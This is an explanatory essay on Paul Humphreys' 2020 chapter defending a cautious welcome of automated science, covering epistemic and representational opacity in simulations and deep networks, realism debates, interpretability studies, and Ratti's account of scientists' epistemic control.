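# Paul Humphreys' "Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed" (2020)

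## What did Humphreys mean by automated science and epistemic opacity?

"Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed" is a 2020 book chapter by Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science best known for his work on computer simulation. Automated science here means science in which machines do tasks that scientists used to do, including discovery. Humphreys is moderately optimistic about it, although he thinks people may be unable to say what some of these machines' internal representations stand for. He drew on ideas he had been developing since the early 2000s about computers as extensions of human abilities and about processes too long or too intricate for any person to follow.

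Humphreys studied logic and physics at Sussex, took degrees in philosophy and statistics at Stanford, and was in the philosophy department at the University of Virginia from 1978 until he retired in 2021. In the university's memorial page, *Paul Humphreys (2022)*, his colleagues credit him with influential work on simulation, emergence, probabilistic causality and explanation. He also set up working groups with data scientists, economists and sociologists on the questions artificial intelligence was raising for their fields.

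Humphreys' chapter is the first in *A Critical Reflection on Automated Science* (2020), edited by Bertolaso and Sterpetti. The book grew out of a March 2018 conference in Rome called "Will Science Remain Human?". In *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, Bertolaso and Sterpetti explain that they kept the conference's question but focused it more on automation, asking whether machines can replace scientists in crucial parts of scientific work. Five of the fourteen chapters after the introduction, beginning with Humphreys', are about whether discovery can be automated. Another five are about computer modelling, mainly in biology and medicine, and four are about ethics and human values.

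Bertolaso and Sterpetti aim to examine the question without prior commitments, but they lean towards scepticism. They point out that anyone who expects machines to make discoveries must assume that an algorithm can do ampliative reasoning, the kind whose conclusions go beyond its premises, and that this is hard to prove. They also think human knowers are indispensable to discovery. Humphreys' chapter, which welcomes automation, is somewhat at odds with their view.

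### Computers as extensions of human abilities

Humphreys' book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) starts from scientific instruments. A microscope detects properties that the naked eye cannot, and scientists often have good grounds for trusting what it detects, so scientific knowledge is not limited to what human senses can detect. Humphreys thought that computers do for calculation what instruments do for observation. Thagard explains the comparison in a review of the book: a physical theory can be applied to the world only through mathematics that somebody can solve, and much of that mathematics is too complex for people to work through unaided.

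A few years later, Humphreys used a good example from chemistry. Quantum mechanics is the basic theory of molecules and in principle determines their energy levels, but nobody can calculate these directly from the theory except for the smallest molecules. Chemists have to use approximations, which they choose partly by what a computer can handle, and without computers they could do very little with the theory.

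Thagard, who had built computational models in psychology and neuroscience, found that the account fitted those fields well. His main complaint was that Humphreys underrated explanation compared with prediction. This complaint matters for what came later because a computer can extend what people can predict without extending what they can explain.

### The hybrid and the automated scenario

Five years after the book, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) answered two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that computational science pushes people "away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke to Kuhn had assumed that people do the science and possess the knowledge it produces. He thought this assumption was no longer safe in a growing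 number of fields, because non-human authorities were now superior to human ones. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a difficulty he called the anthropocentric predicament.

He then distinguished the hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from the automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, the equations, simulations and displays have to suit both the computer and the human reader, and what suits one may not suit the other. The automated scenario removes this constraint because it has no human reader. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected science to remain hybrid in the near term and confined the 2009 paper to the hybrid scenario.

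Under this distinction, a lot of automation still counts as hybrid. Suppose a program solves a research problem without help. If people chose the problem and have to assess the answer, the answer must still be in a form they can use, and their cognitive limits still matter.

*Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with minimal human intervention. This definition allows for piecemeal automation, since a laboratory can automate its measurements and leave the choice of hypothesis to its staff. It can also go further and build a closed loop, in which a program picks an experiment, equipment runs it, and the program uses the result to pick the next one. Musslick and colleagues think such methods could speed up discovery and make results more reproducible.

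Early in 2026, Krenn and Champion wrote in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that artificial intelligence was a powerful scientific tool, but that the autonomous machine scientist was still a goal. They have substantial evidence that it is a powerful tool. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Krenn's own programs have designed quantum-physics experiments that no human physicist had been able to find, and laboratories have built many of them. To reach the goal of an autonomous machine scientist, they argue, researchers first need to define curiosity, surprise and understanding in terms that a machine could compute. Assessments like this date quickly, but Humphreys' automated scenario is a demanding standard, and a machine could do nearly all the work in a field without meeting it.

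### Two definitions of epistemic opacity

Beisbart (2021) traces philosophers' preoccupation with opacity to *Extending Ourselves*, where Humphreys argued that the relation between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know the computational steps. According to Thagard, the book described two ways this can happen: the process may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. In the 2009 paper, Humphreys replaced the single notion with a weaker and a stronger one, and he kept both in a 2011 paper.

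A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially epistemically opaque to a knower if the knower could not know all those elements, given the kind of knower it is. In symbols, let R(P) be the set of relevant elements of a process P, and let K(X, t) be the set of elements that the knower X knows at time t. Then:

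- P is epistemically opaque to X at t if and only if R(P) ⊄ K(X, t), which means that at least one relevant element lies outside what X knows at t.
- P is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if, given the nature of X, there is no possible time t at which R(P) ⊆ K(X, t).

Both definitions include a knower, X, so opacity is always relative to X. The weaker definition also includes a particular time, so weak opacity can end. For example, physicists usually need weeks to work out the physical processes that make one of Krenn's new machine-designed experiments succeed, and those processes are opaque to them only until they do. Essential opacity cannot end this way while X remains the same kind of knower.

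The weaker and stronger definitions are easy to confuse. Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes the 2011 paper with an ellipsis that joins "at time t" from the weaker definition to the impossibility in the stronger one, which produces a definition that matches neither.

Humphreys' definitions don't specify what belongs in R(P). He says only that this depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification while another skips it as trivial. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether users of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. The same dispute arises for computers. If all that matters is whether a program is reliable, and a physicist can establish that by testing it, then R(P) shrinks and much of the opacity disappears.

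### A simulation that nobody could check

Suppose a simulation takes 10^15 steps, each as simple as adding two numbers. A supercomputer that performs 10^15 operations a second finishes it in one second. A person checking one step a second, day and night, would need about 32 million years. In 80 years, they would check about 2.5 billion steps, or one in every 400,000.

This person could check any individual step in a second, but they cannot know all of the steps. Being able to know each one does not imply being able to know them all. The process is essentially opaque to them even though it contains nothing difficult.

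If eight billion people shared the work and each checked one step a second, they would finish in about a day and a half. No one person would know all the steps, but the same is true of large scientific collaborations, where each member relies on the others. Humphreys acknowledges the parallel but says it is limited, because the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no group could in practice reproduce or understand them either. The arithmetic supports him for runs much longer than this one, since checking 10^20 steps would take the same eight billion people about 400 years.

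A critic might reply that 32 million years of checking is only impractical, since a tireless person with a long enough life could do it, and that "impossible, given the nature of X" should mean something stronger. Humphreys would not have accepted this idealisation. He called Frigg and Reiss's talk of a future computer that calculates every state instantly "a philosophical fantasy", and he observed that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes a million years to run. By the same standard, a short life and a slow rate of checking are part of a human knower's nature. Someone who sets those limits aside will find only the weaker kind of opacity in most simulations, which makes the stronger claim much less convincing.

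### Degrees of opacity, and opacity without a limited knower

Humphreys' definitions sort processes into opaque and not opaque, though he remarked in a footnote that readers could define partial opacity for themselves. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, takes up the suggestion. A process may be less opaque to an expert than to a novice, or less opaque to the same person next year, and scientists can sometimes reduce the opacity by changing the process. His example is a pendulum of length L, swinging under gravity g at an angle θ from the vertical. Its equation of motion is

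d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as a problem for numerical simulation. (An exact solution exists in terms of elliptic functions, but his argument does not depend on it.) For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, and substituting θ for sin θ gives an equation with a textbook solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. Anyone who knows the mathematics can follow every line of the derivation. San Pedro concludes that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque.

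One could object that the physicist has stopped simulating and started solving equations. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can cover choosing, simplifying and solving a model, not just the number-crunching. He also concedes that the opacity may have moved into the expert's judgement about when the shortcut is safe. That judgement matters because the error from replacing sin θ with θ grows from about half a per cent at 10 degrees to about 21 per cent at 60 degrees. The transparent process differs from the simulation and answers a narrower question. Humphreys could accept all this, since he had already granted, in reply to Frigg and Reiss, that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found analytic solutions to the equations. San Pedro grants that most simulations of complex systems can't be made transparent this way.

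Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, has a more basic disagreement with Humphreys. The usual accounts attribute opacity to people's lack of technical skill, their failure to follow best practice, or the limits that all humans have. Alvarado argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any of these limits and would remain if they were removed. Humphreys' weaker definition can accommodate this because it requires only that X lacks the knowledge, whatever the reason. The stronger definition is harder to reconcile with it because it requires the nature of X to make the knowledge impossible.

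Machine learning also poses a different problem for the definitions. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, apply the weaker definition to models in which training adjusts millions of numerical weights, or trillions in the largest. People cannot monitor that many adjustments directly, so the counting argument about simulations applies again. But a climate scientist who writes a conventional simulation starts with equations whose terms stand for quantities such as temperature and pressure. Buijsman and Durán point out that, outside neuroscience, machine learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. Someone with enough time could check every step of such a model and still not know what any of its numbers represented. Humphreys called this problem representational opacity, and it is the main subject of the 2020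 chapter.

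## What is representational opacity, and can a network's representations be about the world?

Representational opacity means not knowing what a system's internal representations stand for. Humphreys and Rafael Alvarado introduced the term in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), an essay about the economic and cultural effects of big data. They observed that some of these representations have features that match no familiar linguistic concept, and asked whether some might be "permanently unknowable". (Ramón Alvarado, who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, is a different person.)

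Humphreys made representational opacity central to the 2020 chapter and, according to Bertolaso and Sterpetti, developed the idea by analogy with epistemic opacity. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A conventional climate simulation is epistemically opaque because it has too many steps for a person to check, but its variables have known meanings. A student could check every step of a very small neural network by hand and still might not know what its intermediate values represent.

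Whether representational opacity is a separate kind of opacity or a special case of epistemic opacity depends on which elements of a process count as relevant, which Humphreys left open. If they include what the numbers stand for, the student doesn't know all the relevant elements, and the small network is epistemically opaque too. Even then, the network's opacity has a different cause and remedy from the simulation's. More time or a faster checker would help with the simulation but not with the network, because the student has already finished checking it.

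### How training produces a code that nobody chose

A deep neural network is a layered mathematical function. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function g to the total. In symbols, the output of unit n is

aₙ = g(Σₘ wₙₘ aₘ),

where the aₘ are the outputs of the previous layer and the wₙₘ are the weights. The layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

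People choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but not what a hidden unit will respond to. Humphreys says on p. 22 of the chapter, in a passage Ratti quotes, that the details of the internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". So nobody can look up what a hidden unit means the way a programmer can look up what a variable means in a conventional simulation.

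Humphreys also described these representations as implicit, which means that someone has to transform them, or draw an inference from them, to find out what they refer to. He explained the term in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, a post for the Brains Blog, where he separated it from opacity and gave an example of each combination:

| | Transparent to people | Opaque to people |
|---|---|---|
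| **Explicit** (no transformation needed) | The axioms of arithmetic | Hieroglyphics before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone |
| **Implicit** (transformation needed) | The content of an encrypted message | A sinogram |

A sinogram is the raw record from a CT scanner. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much each ray loses on the way. A small dense object at position (x, y) shows up at angle θ at the position

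s = x cos θ + y sin θ,

so as the angle changes, it traces a wave. A whole body produces thousands of overlapping waves, and few people can see an organ in them, although Humphreys had heard that expert radiographers can read some sinograms. A computer can recover the image with a known piece of mathematics, the inverse Radon transformation.

Engineers have that transformation because they know how the scanner made the record. With deep networks, Humphreys wrote, "the methods for making the required inferences are unknown". Ratti quotes this from p. 12 but gives no year. It may come from the chapter, which runs from p. 11 to p. 26, or from a 2021 paper by Humphreys that Ratti had just been discussing.

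### A code spread over two units

The representations are also distributed: each feature is spread over many units, and each unit helps to code many features. In a local representation, by contrast, each element stands for one thing. Here is an illustration, which is not Humphreys' own. Suppose a network has two hidden units and has to keep track of three features of its input. Training might settle on this code:

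- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If the first unit is at −0.5, the feature could equally well be B or C, so the unit can't be labeled with a meaning of its own. An observer needs the values of both units and the three directions to decode a reading, which is done by taking the dot product of the reading with each direction. For (−0.5, 0.87), the results are −0.5 for A, about 1 for B and about −0.5 for C, so the feature is B.

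An observer who knows the two numbers exactly still can't interpret them without the directions, and can't work out the directions from the numbers alone. If training had rotated all three arrows by 90 degrees and adjusted the later weights to match, the network could have given exactly the same outputs from different hidden numbers. The code is also ambiguous, because when A, B and C occur together, their arrows add up to (0, 0), which is also the total when no features are present. Such a code works well only if the features rarely occur together, and the observer would have to know that too.

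Real networks have thousands of units in a layer, so finding the directions is much harder. But this kind of difficulty is not always permanent, since scholars did learn to read hieroglyphics.

### The parallel with scientific realism

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Bertolaso and Sterpetti mention that Humphreys drew parallels between the problem of realism and the problem of internal representations in deep networks. They don't describe the parallels, but the main one is probably that both problems concern whether predictive success is a reason to believe that a theory or representation refers to something real. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, but physicists believe in electrons because theories that include them predict so well. Similarly, nobody can tell what a hidden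 representation refers to by looking at it, but people can see that the network predicts well.

Humphreys allowed that a network's representations may refer to aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret" (p. 22).

Realists usually defend their view with the no-miracles argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues (2024), in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, extend this argument to machines. They ask what best explains the success of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, and answer that such systems may accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. They also conclude that if the standard argument is sound, so is the version for AI. This conditional claim will not persuade anyone who already rejects the standard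 argument.

In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold2 predicted about two thirds of the test protein structures to within experimental accuracy, as Boge (2024) recounts in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. But its designers had built in information about evolution, physical forces and geometry, so some of what it gets right about proteins was there before training. Its success is therefore only partly evidence about representations it constructed itself.

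Shortcuts are a bigger problem for the realist. A network may learn to recognise eagles from the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs, or cancer from a non-medical mark on the scan. Both networks respond to something real and predict well on similar pictures, but they have learned about photographers or hospitals rather than eagles or tumours. To rule this out, a realist must require the network to succeed on cases where the shortcut would fail. Scientific realists often judge theories in a similar way, giving more credit for predictions of a new kind than for fitting old data.

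Even then, a realist about networks believes less than a realist about electrons. A theory of electrons describes them as having a certain charge and mass, which physicists can test in other experiments. A successful but opaque network gives its users reason to think that it represents something in the world, but doesn't show them what.

Anti-realists would not go even that far. Bas van Fraassen holds that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is right about what can be observed. A scientist who took this view of a network would trust its predictions and have no opinion about what its hidden units refer to. Kyle Stanford, another critic of realism, points out that scientists have repeatedly replaced successful theories with alternatives that the earlier evidence supported just as well, but which nobody had thought of at the time. He concludes that today's theories probably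 have such "unconceived alternatives" too.

A similar argument applies to networks without relying on history. Researchers can train the same architecture twice on the same data and get different weights, often with similar accuracy. It seems odd to say that both sets of hidden numbers describe the world correctly when they differ. The realist can reply that only the structure needs to match, and researchers can check whether it does. As the two-unit example shows, two codes can differ in every number and still be rotated versions of each other.

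In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky use machine learning to answer Stanford's argument against realism. They suggest that scientists miss alternatives partly because human minds have default ways of thinking. A machine without those defaults could search the possibilities compatible with the available evidence and produce examples that scientists had overlooked. They propose using adversarial machine learning to do this. In its best-known form, one network generates artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data, which forces the first to improve. Scientists would then compare what the machine generates with their own ideas of what is possible. A theory that survived this comparison would have fewer unknown rivals, so realists would have more reason to believe it.

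They see this as better than the usual realist response to Stanford, which is to believe only a small core of each theory. They argue that this strategy, taken too far, leaves realists committed to less than the evidence justifies.

Spelda and Stritecky limit their proposal to rival theories that fit the present evidence but differ about phenomena not yet observed, and exclude rivals that agree on every possible observation. They also accept that people would have to combine the machine's output with their own ideas, and could do so in more than one way. But the machine generates possible phenomena, whereas Stanford's alternatives are theories, so somebody still has to think of the theory that would explain an unexpected example. And since the generator learns from the available evidence, an example it produces may be a model error rather than a real possibility. Spelda and Stritecky do not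 regard representational opacity as an obstacle to this kind of partnership, but it would make such errors harder to spot.

### Do the parts of a network stand for anything?

Realists and anti-realists who argue about whether hidden representations are accurate assume that such representations exist. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks this seems obvious because people have confused two meanings of "representation". Neuroscientists and AI researchers often use the word in a functional sense, calling a pattern of activity a representation because of what it does inside the system. Philosophers of science usually use it in a relational sense, to mean that a model stands in some relation to a target in the world, such as similarity. Humphreys' question about reference requires the relational sense, but a hidden layer can easily be a representation in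 only the functional sense.

Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, since people interpret its inputs and outputs as quantities such as height in centimetres, but he sees no good reason to assign meanings to its individual units and layers. In a regression equation, nearly every term corresponds to something measured. Duede thinks a deep network is more like a lattice gas, a model physicists have used for fluids, in which time advances in steps and everything sits on a two-dimensional grid. The model reproduces large-scale flow well enough, but the grid would be a badly misleading description of real water.

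In one of his examples, from materials science, Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of compounds from the elements they contain. They reported that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers tracked interactions between elements, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed from the start that the layers had contents of this kind. This seems too harsh about the first layer. If nobody gave the network the periodic table and its units still sort the elements that way, that is some evidence that they respond to a real chemical pattern. The claim that later layers combine these groupings into chemical knowledge goes much further, and Duede is right that the mathematics doesn't establish it. Each layer is a function of the one before, but that doesn't show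 that the layers' meanings combine as well.

He also argues that in a fully distributed code, where every weight affects how the network represents everything, the contribution of any one unit is an accident of training. A slightly different dataset or another training run would change it. This is a good argument against giving meanings to single units, but a weaker one against giving meanings to directions. In the two-unit example, the first unit means nothing alone and would change with any rotation, but the arrow for B still picks out B.

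Duede's most direct challenge to Humphreys is to ask what reason people would have to believe that a network's contents exist if they could not interpret them even in principle. Humphreys raises the possibility of aspects of reality that people can't interpret, and these would be such contents. The only available answer seems to be the realist one, that the network's success would be hard to explain if the contents did not exist. Duede would probably reply that the success of the whole network is no evidence about its parts.

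Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, explains that the question matters because, on the dominant view among philosophers of modelling, people can learn about a target from a model only if the model represents it. Kieval uses the term "scientific representation" for a representation that entitles its users to draw conclusions about the target. If a generic deep network fell short of this standard, scientists might still rely on its predictions, but they could not learn about the world by studying its interior. A network built around existing knowledge of its subject, as AlphaFold2 was, might meet the standard.

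### What researchers have managed to decode

In his Brains Blog post, however, Humphreys gave an example of opaque representations becoming transparent. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus mapped the hidden layers of an image-recognition network back to pixels and showed that the early layers responded to edges and then to combinations of edges. Humphreys added that it was an open question whether the method had found these representations or created them.

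Boge discusses two later studies by Bau and colleagues that help with this question. The first, from 2017, measured how well single units in image-recognition networks match human concepts. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeded only about 0.5% of the time. They marked the parts of each image where the activation exceeded this threshold and compared them with the parts that people had labelled as, say, "dog". The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. If 100 pixels are marked, 150 are labelled and 50 are both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The best matches were in the later layers, where some units corresponded to houses or dogs.

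A match like this is only a correlation. In the second study, from 2018, the researchers intervened on a network that generates pictures. They found units that matched trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees appeared in the pictures. It's hard to dismiss this result as a product of the decoding method, because the network's own output changed as expected from the decoding.

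The 2017 method scores units one at a time, so it would miss a code like the one in the two-unit example. Many researchers have since turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which look for directions across many units. But a researcher who scores units or directions against a list of human labels can still find only what is on the list, and the representations that worried Humphreys would not be on it. In a comment under his post, he pointed out that people train most image-labelling networks on human categories and want outputs they can use, so he was not surprised that the insides of such networks tend to line up with familiar concepts.

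Boge doesn't think even the tree units amount to a concept. The picture-generating network also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges, and it put these smudges into bedrooms along with the beds. A person who knows what a bed is would not connect the two, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels go together but had no concept of a bed. (The researchers could improve the pictures by switching the smudge units off, which suggests that beds and smudges depended on at least partly separate units.) He calls structures like the tree units functional concept proxies. A structure is such a proxy for a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in T, but fails to do so in some task outside T.

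This allows Boge to restate Humphreys' worry without assuming that networks have meaningful representations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, and machine learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed through shortcuts. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset might develop proxies for real features that generalise well but for which humans have no concept. Its predictions would be right for good reasons that nobody could state.

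Particle physics comes close to this. Networks used there seem to learn on their own complex quantities that physicists normally calculate from simpler measurements. Physicists can recognise these quantities because they already had names for them. In his comment, Humphreys asked readers for a harder example. The network would be trained without human labels, and its hidden representations would match no existing linguistic concept, but people could still interpret them in a stable way.

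*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference abstract, gives a reason why such cases may be hard to find. Translating an unsupervised model's output into scientific concepts can require theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help us understand. The Rosetta Stone helped scholars decipher hieroglyphs because it repeated its message in Greek, which they could already read. A scientist who uses such a model in a field with little theory may have no equivalent of the Greek text.

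## Why welcome science that people cannot follow, and why only cautiously?

Humphreys' case for a cautious welcome draws on the 2020 chapter and on work he had been publishing since 2004. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Scientists already get knowledge from instruments and computers that detect or calculate what people cannot. Humphreys argued this in *Extending Ourselves*.
2. So what people can work out or understand does not set the limits of scientific knowledge. This premise is a reconstruction. It rests on the 2009 paper, where Humphreys questioned whether people still belong at the centre of epistemology, and on a 2021 paper in which, according to Ratti, he sketched a notion of "machine knowledge".
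3. Deep networks construct their own internal representations, which may refer to aspects of the world that people cannot interpret. This comes from p. 22 of the chapter.
4. So automated methods can add to scientific knowledge, sometimes where people could not have added to it themselves. Bertolaso and Sterpetti attribute a moderately optimistic view of this kind to the chapter, but the route to it from the earlier premises is a reconstruction.
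5. People who work with machines have to translate what the machines produce into terms they can use and judge, and representational opacity may leave them with no way to do so. The need for translation comes from the hybrid scenario of the 2009 paper and the opacity from the chapter. Joining the two is a reconstruction, though Ratti joins them in the same way.

**Conclusion:** people should welcome automated science, but cautiously. This is the chapter's title.

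The argument depends heavily on comparing neural networks with earlier scientific tools. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, traces this comparison to the 1990s, when Humphreys noticed that neural networks raised questions philosophers were already discussing about Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Physicists used these simulations even though some were impossible to follow in practice.

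A toy example shows why that was reasonable. To estimate π, a program scatters a million random points over a square and calculates the share p that land inside a quarter-circle whose radius is the side of the square. The estimate is 4p. Nobody looks at the points, but probability theory gives the typical error for N points, 4√(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.0016 for a million points.

Users of a trained network have a similar but weaker error estimate. If the network classifies 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, the typical error of that percentage is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation applies only to new images from the same source as the test images, so it no longer holds if a hospital buys a different scanner. The Monte Carlo comparison therefore supports welcoming networks when the tests resemble the intended use, but gives very little support in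 other cases.

Humphreys had said in *Conceptual Sea Changes* (2010) that computational methods speed science up and also change its concepts and representations in ways that many traditional philosophical positions are poorly equipped to handle.

### What caution would involve

Humphreys' argument implies a precaution, although neither the editors' summary of the chapter nor the passages Ratti quotes from it list any. If people may be unable to interpret a network's representations, they need a way to judge its results without interpreting those representations. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, counts Humphreys among the philosophers who think scientists can be justified in relying on opaque systems, and describes testing, verification and validation as the usual grounds for doing so.

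Governments have long dealt with a related problem. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on an academic blog, argues that state bureaucracies produce the kind of opacity Humphreys describes. States responded by recruiting specialists and setting up institutions to monitor and audit the processes and staff. An auditor can check a sample of a tax office's files to see whether the clerks applied the rules, without following every decision. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because the clerks write their files in words the auditor knows and can answer questions about them.

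### Was Humphreys an optimist or a pessimist?

Bertolaso and Sterpetti call Humphreys' view moderately optimistic, but Ratti calls it pessimistic. Ratti reads Humphreys as predicting that humans will lose all control over science that uses machine learning.

The editors describe what Humphreys expected automated methods to contribute to scientific knowledge, whereas Ratti describes what Humphreys expected to happen to scientists. The two descriptions are compatible, and Humphreys seems best read as hopeful that knowledge will grow but doubtful that people will remain central to producing it.

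Even the doubt is milder than Ratti suggests. Humphreys wrote that people are "perhaps" unable to interpret some aspects of reality, which is a much weaker claim than that they will lose control of science. He also described the move away from the centre as something that was happening, which is bad only if people ought to be there. The vocabulary of control is Ratti's, and he says that he translated Humphreys' concerns into it.

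### Ratti's two conditions for epistemic control

Ratti adapted that vocabulary from a debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had argued that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person may be unable to influence or understand the weapon. Ratti's version for science has two conditions, which apply to anything from a single instrument to a whole project:

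- **Tracking:** it must respond to the standards that the relevant scientists accept.
- **Tracing:** at least one scientist must be able to say, in terms the field accepts, how it reached its result.

Humphreys' example is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. Biologists can track the process by checking each stage against current benchmarks, and trace it by explaining how the stages produced the final result. Tracking and tracing come in degrees, so control does too. Even perfect control doesn't guarantee that a method is good, but it makes scientists more likely to notice if the method is bad.

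Machine learning can weaken both. In psychiatric imaging, researchers used to choose the features for a model, such as the thickness of the cortex, and a psychiatrist could say why each one mattered. A deep network can construct its own features from the raw scan, and these may correspond to nothing in psychiatry. It is then hard to tell whether the model responds to psychiatric standards, or to explain its result in psychiatric terms. Ratti accepts this much of Humphreys' argument but has two objections to what he thinks Humphreys concluded from it.

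### Does opacity matter for every goal?

The first objection is that opacity hinders only some scientific goals. Biologists who want to explain a cancer mechanistically have to identify the entities involved and show how their activities fit together. To get such an explanation from a network, they would have to match its components with biological ones and translate the relations between those components. Ratti and López-Rubio argued in an earlier paper that the best-performing models are too large for this to be possible.

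Sorting tumours into molecular types is different because researchers can check whether the network's classes pick out stable conditions by comparing them with clinical and laboratory measurements, without knowing what any component means. Ratti concludes that opacity reduces control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals".

Humphreys could accept the contrast between the two tasks but reject the word "narrow". Ratti himself later says that molecular biologists regard mechanistic explanation as the goal of their discipline, so losing control over it is a large loss. Humphreys could add that the classification case works because doctors already have measurements to compare the classes with. If a network's classes included a possible new tumour type that matched none of these measurements, doctors could follow the patients for some years to see whether the type predicted survival or response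 to treatment. Until then, they would have to decide how far to rely on a class that nobody could interpret.

### Do human choices keep people in control?

Ratti's other objection is that the internal representations are only one part of a machine learning system. People define the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as good performance, and these decisions require judgement because the values behind them are vague. A developer who wants a model to use few resources must decide whether to count elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the data. The values can also conflict. A medical dataset that represents poorer areas properly may contain records with many gaps, so the developer may have to trade representativeness against quality.

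Another of his examples is the F-measure, a common score for classifiers. Precision, P, is the share of the model's positive results that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of true cases that it finds. The score combines them as

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

and someone has to choose β. Take two made-up tumour detectors. Detector A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and detector B has the reverse. The results are:

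| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** (few false alarms) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| **Detector B** (few missed tumours) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Which detector is better depends on whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and no one can work that out from the data. Ratti thinks choices like this bring people back to the centre of science and give them at least partial control.

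Humphreys had already granted most of this in the chapter. Ratti reports that he accepted that people build the hardware, software and architectures. His point was about what the machine constructs afterwards. A doctor who sets β = 2 has chosen detector B, but still doesn't know what B responds to in a scan. Similarly, an editor who commissions a report in a language they can't read chooses its subject and length but can't tell whether it is any good.

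The objection would also weaken as machines make more of the choices. Ratti himself mentions the trend toward automating feature design, and in the fully automated scenario machines would make all of these choices. But he is right that people have more influence on today's hybrid science than a discussion of hidden layers alone would suggest.

### Tools that steer their users

Ratti then concedes a point that brings him closer to Humphreys. Following the philosopher Hans Radder, he argues that a technology works only if the people around it behave in certain ways, so adopting it commits them to norms they may not have chosen. For example, a chemist who wants to adapt a large pretrained model to a new task may find it too expensive to adjust all of its billions of parameters. The chemist then adjusts only a few, and "adaptable" comes to mean whatever can be done by adjusting those few.

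The same thing can happen to the aims of a whole field. Biologists who take up machine learning find it good at prediction and classification but nearly useless for mechanistic explanation, so their research drifts towards the first two. Ratti concludes that scientists can have only partial control and should use these tools with caution. He adds that probably every scientific method steers its users to some extent.

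Ratti's point may help Humphreys more than it hurts him. Ratti presents the steering as a second threat to control, separate from the style of representation that Humphreys worried about. But in the cancer example, the biologists change their aims because they can't interpret the models, which is an effect of opacity. The steering also makes the first objection less comforting. If opacity is harmless for classification, and biologists now do more classifying partly for that reason, the goals that opacity does harm may get less attention. Ratti does add that the change can happen without anyone deciding on it. He and Humphreys give much the same practical advice.

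### Checking an answer without following the process

Suppose a computer reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm this, without knowing how the computer found them. Checking an output is sometimes much easier than following the process that produced it.

Duede relies on this difference. He argues that scientists can often verify a network's output independently, and that the network's opacity is then irrelevant to whether they should believe the result. Philosophers have traditionally separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. A scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream, or from a better source such as an opaque network, as long as the evidence for it comes from somewhere else.

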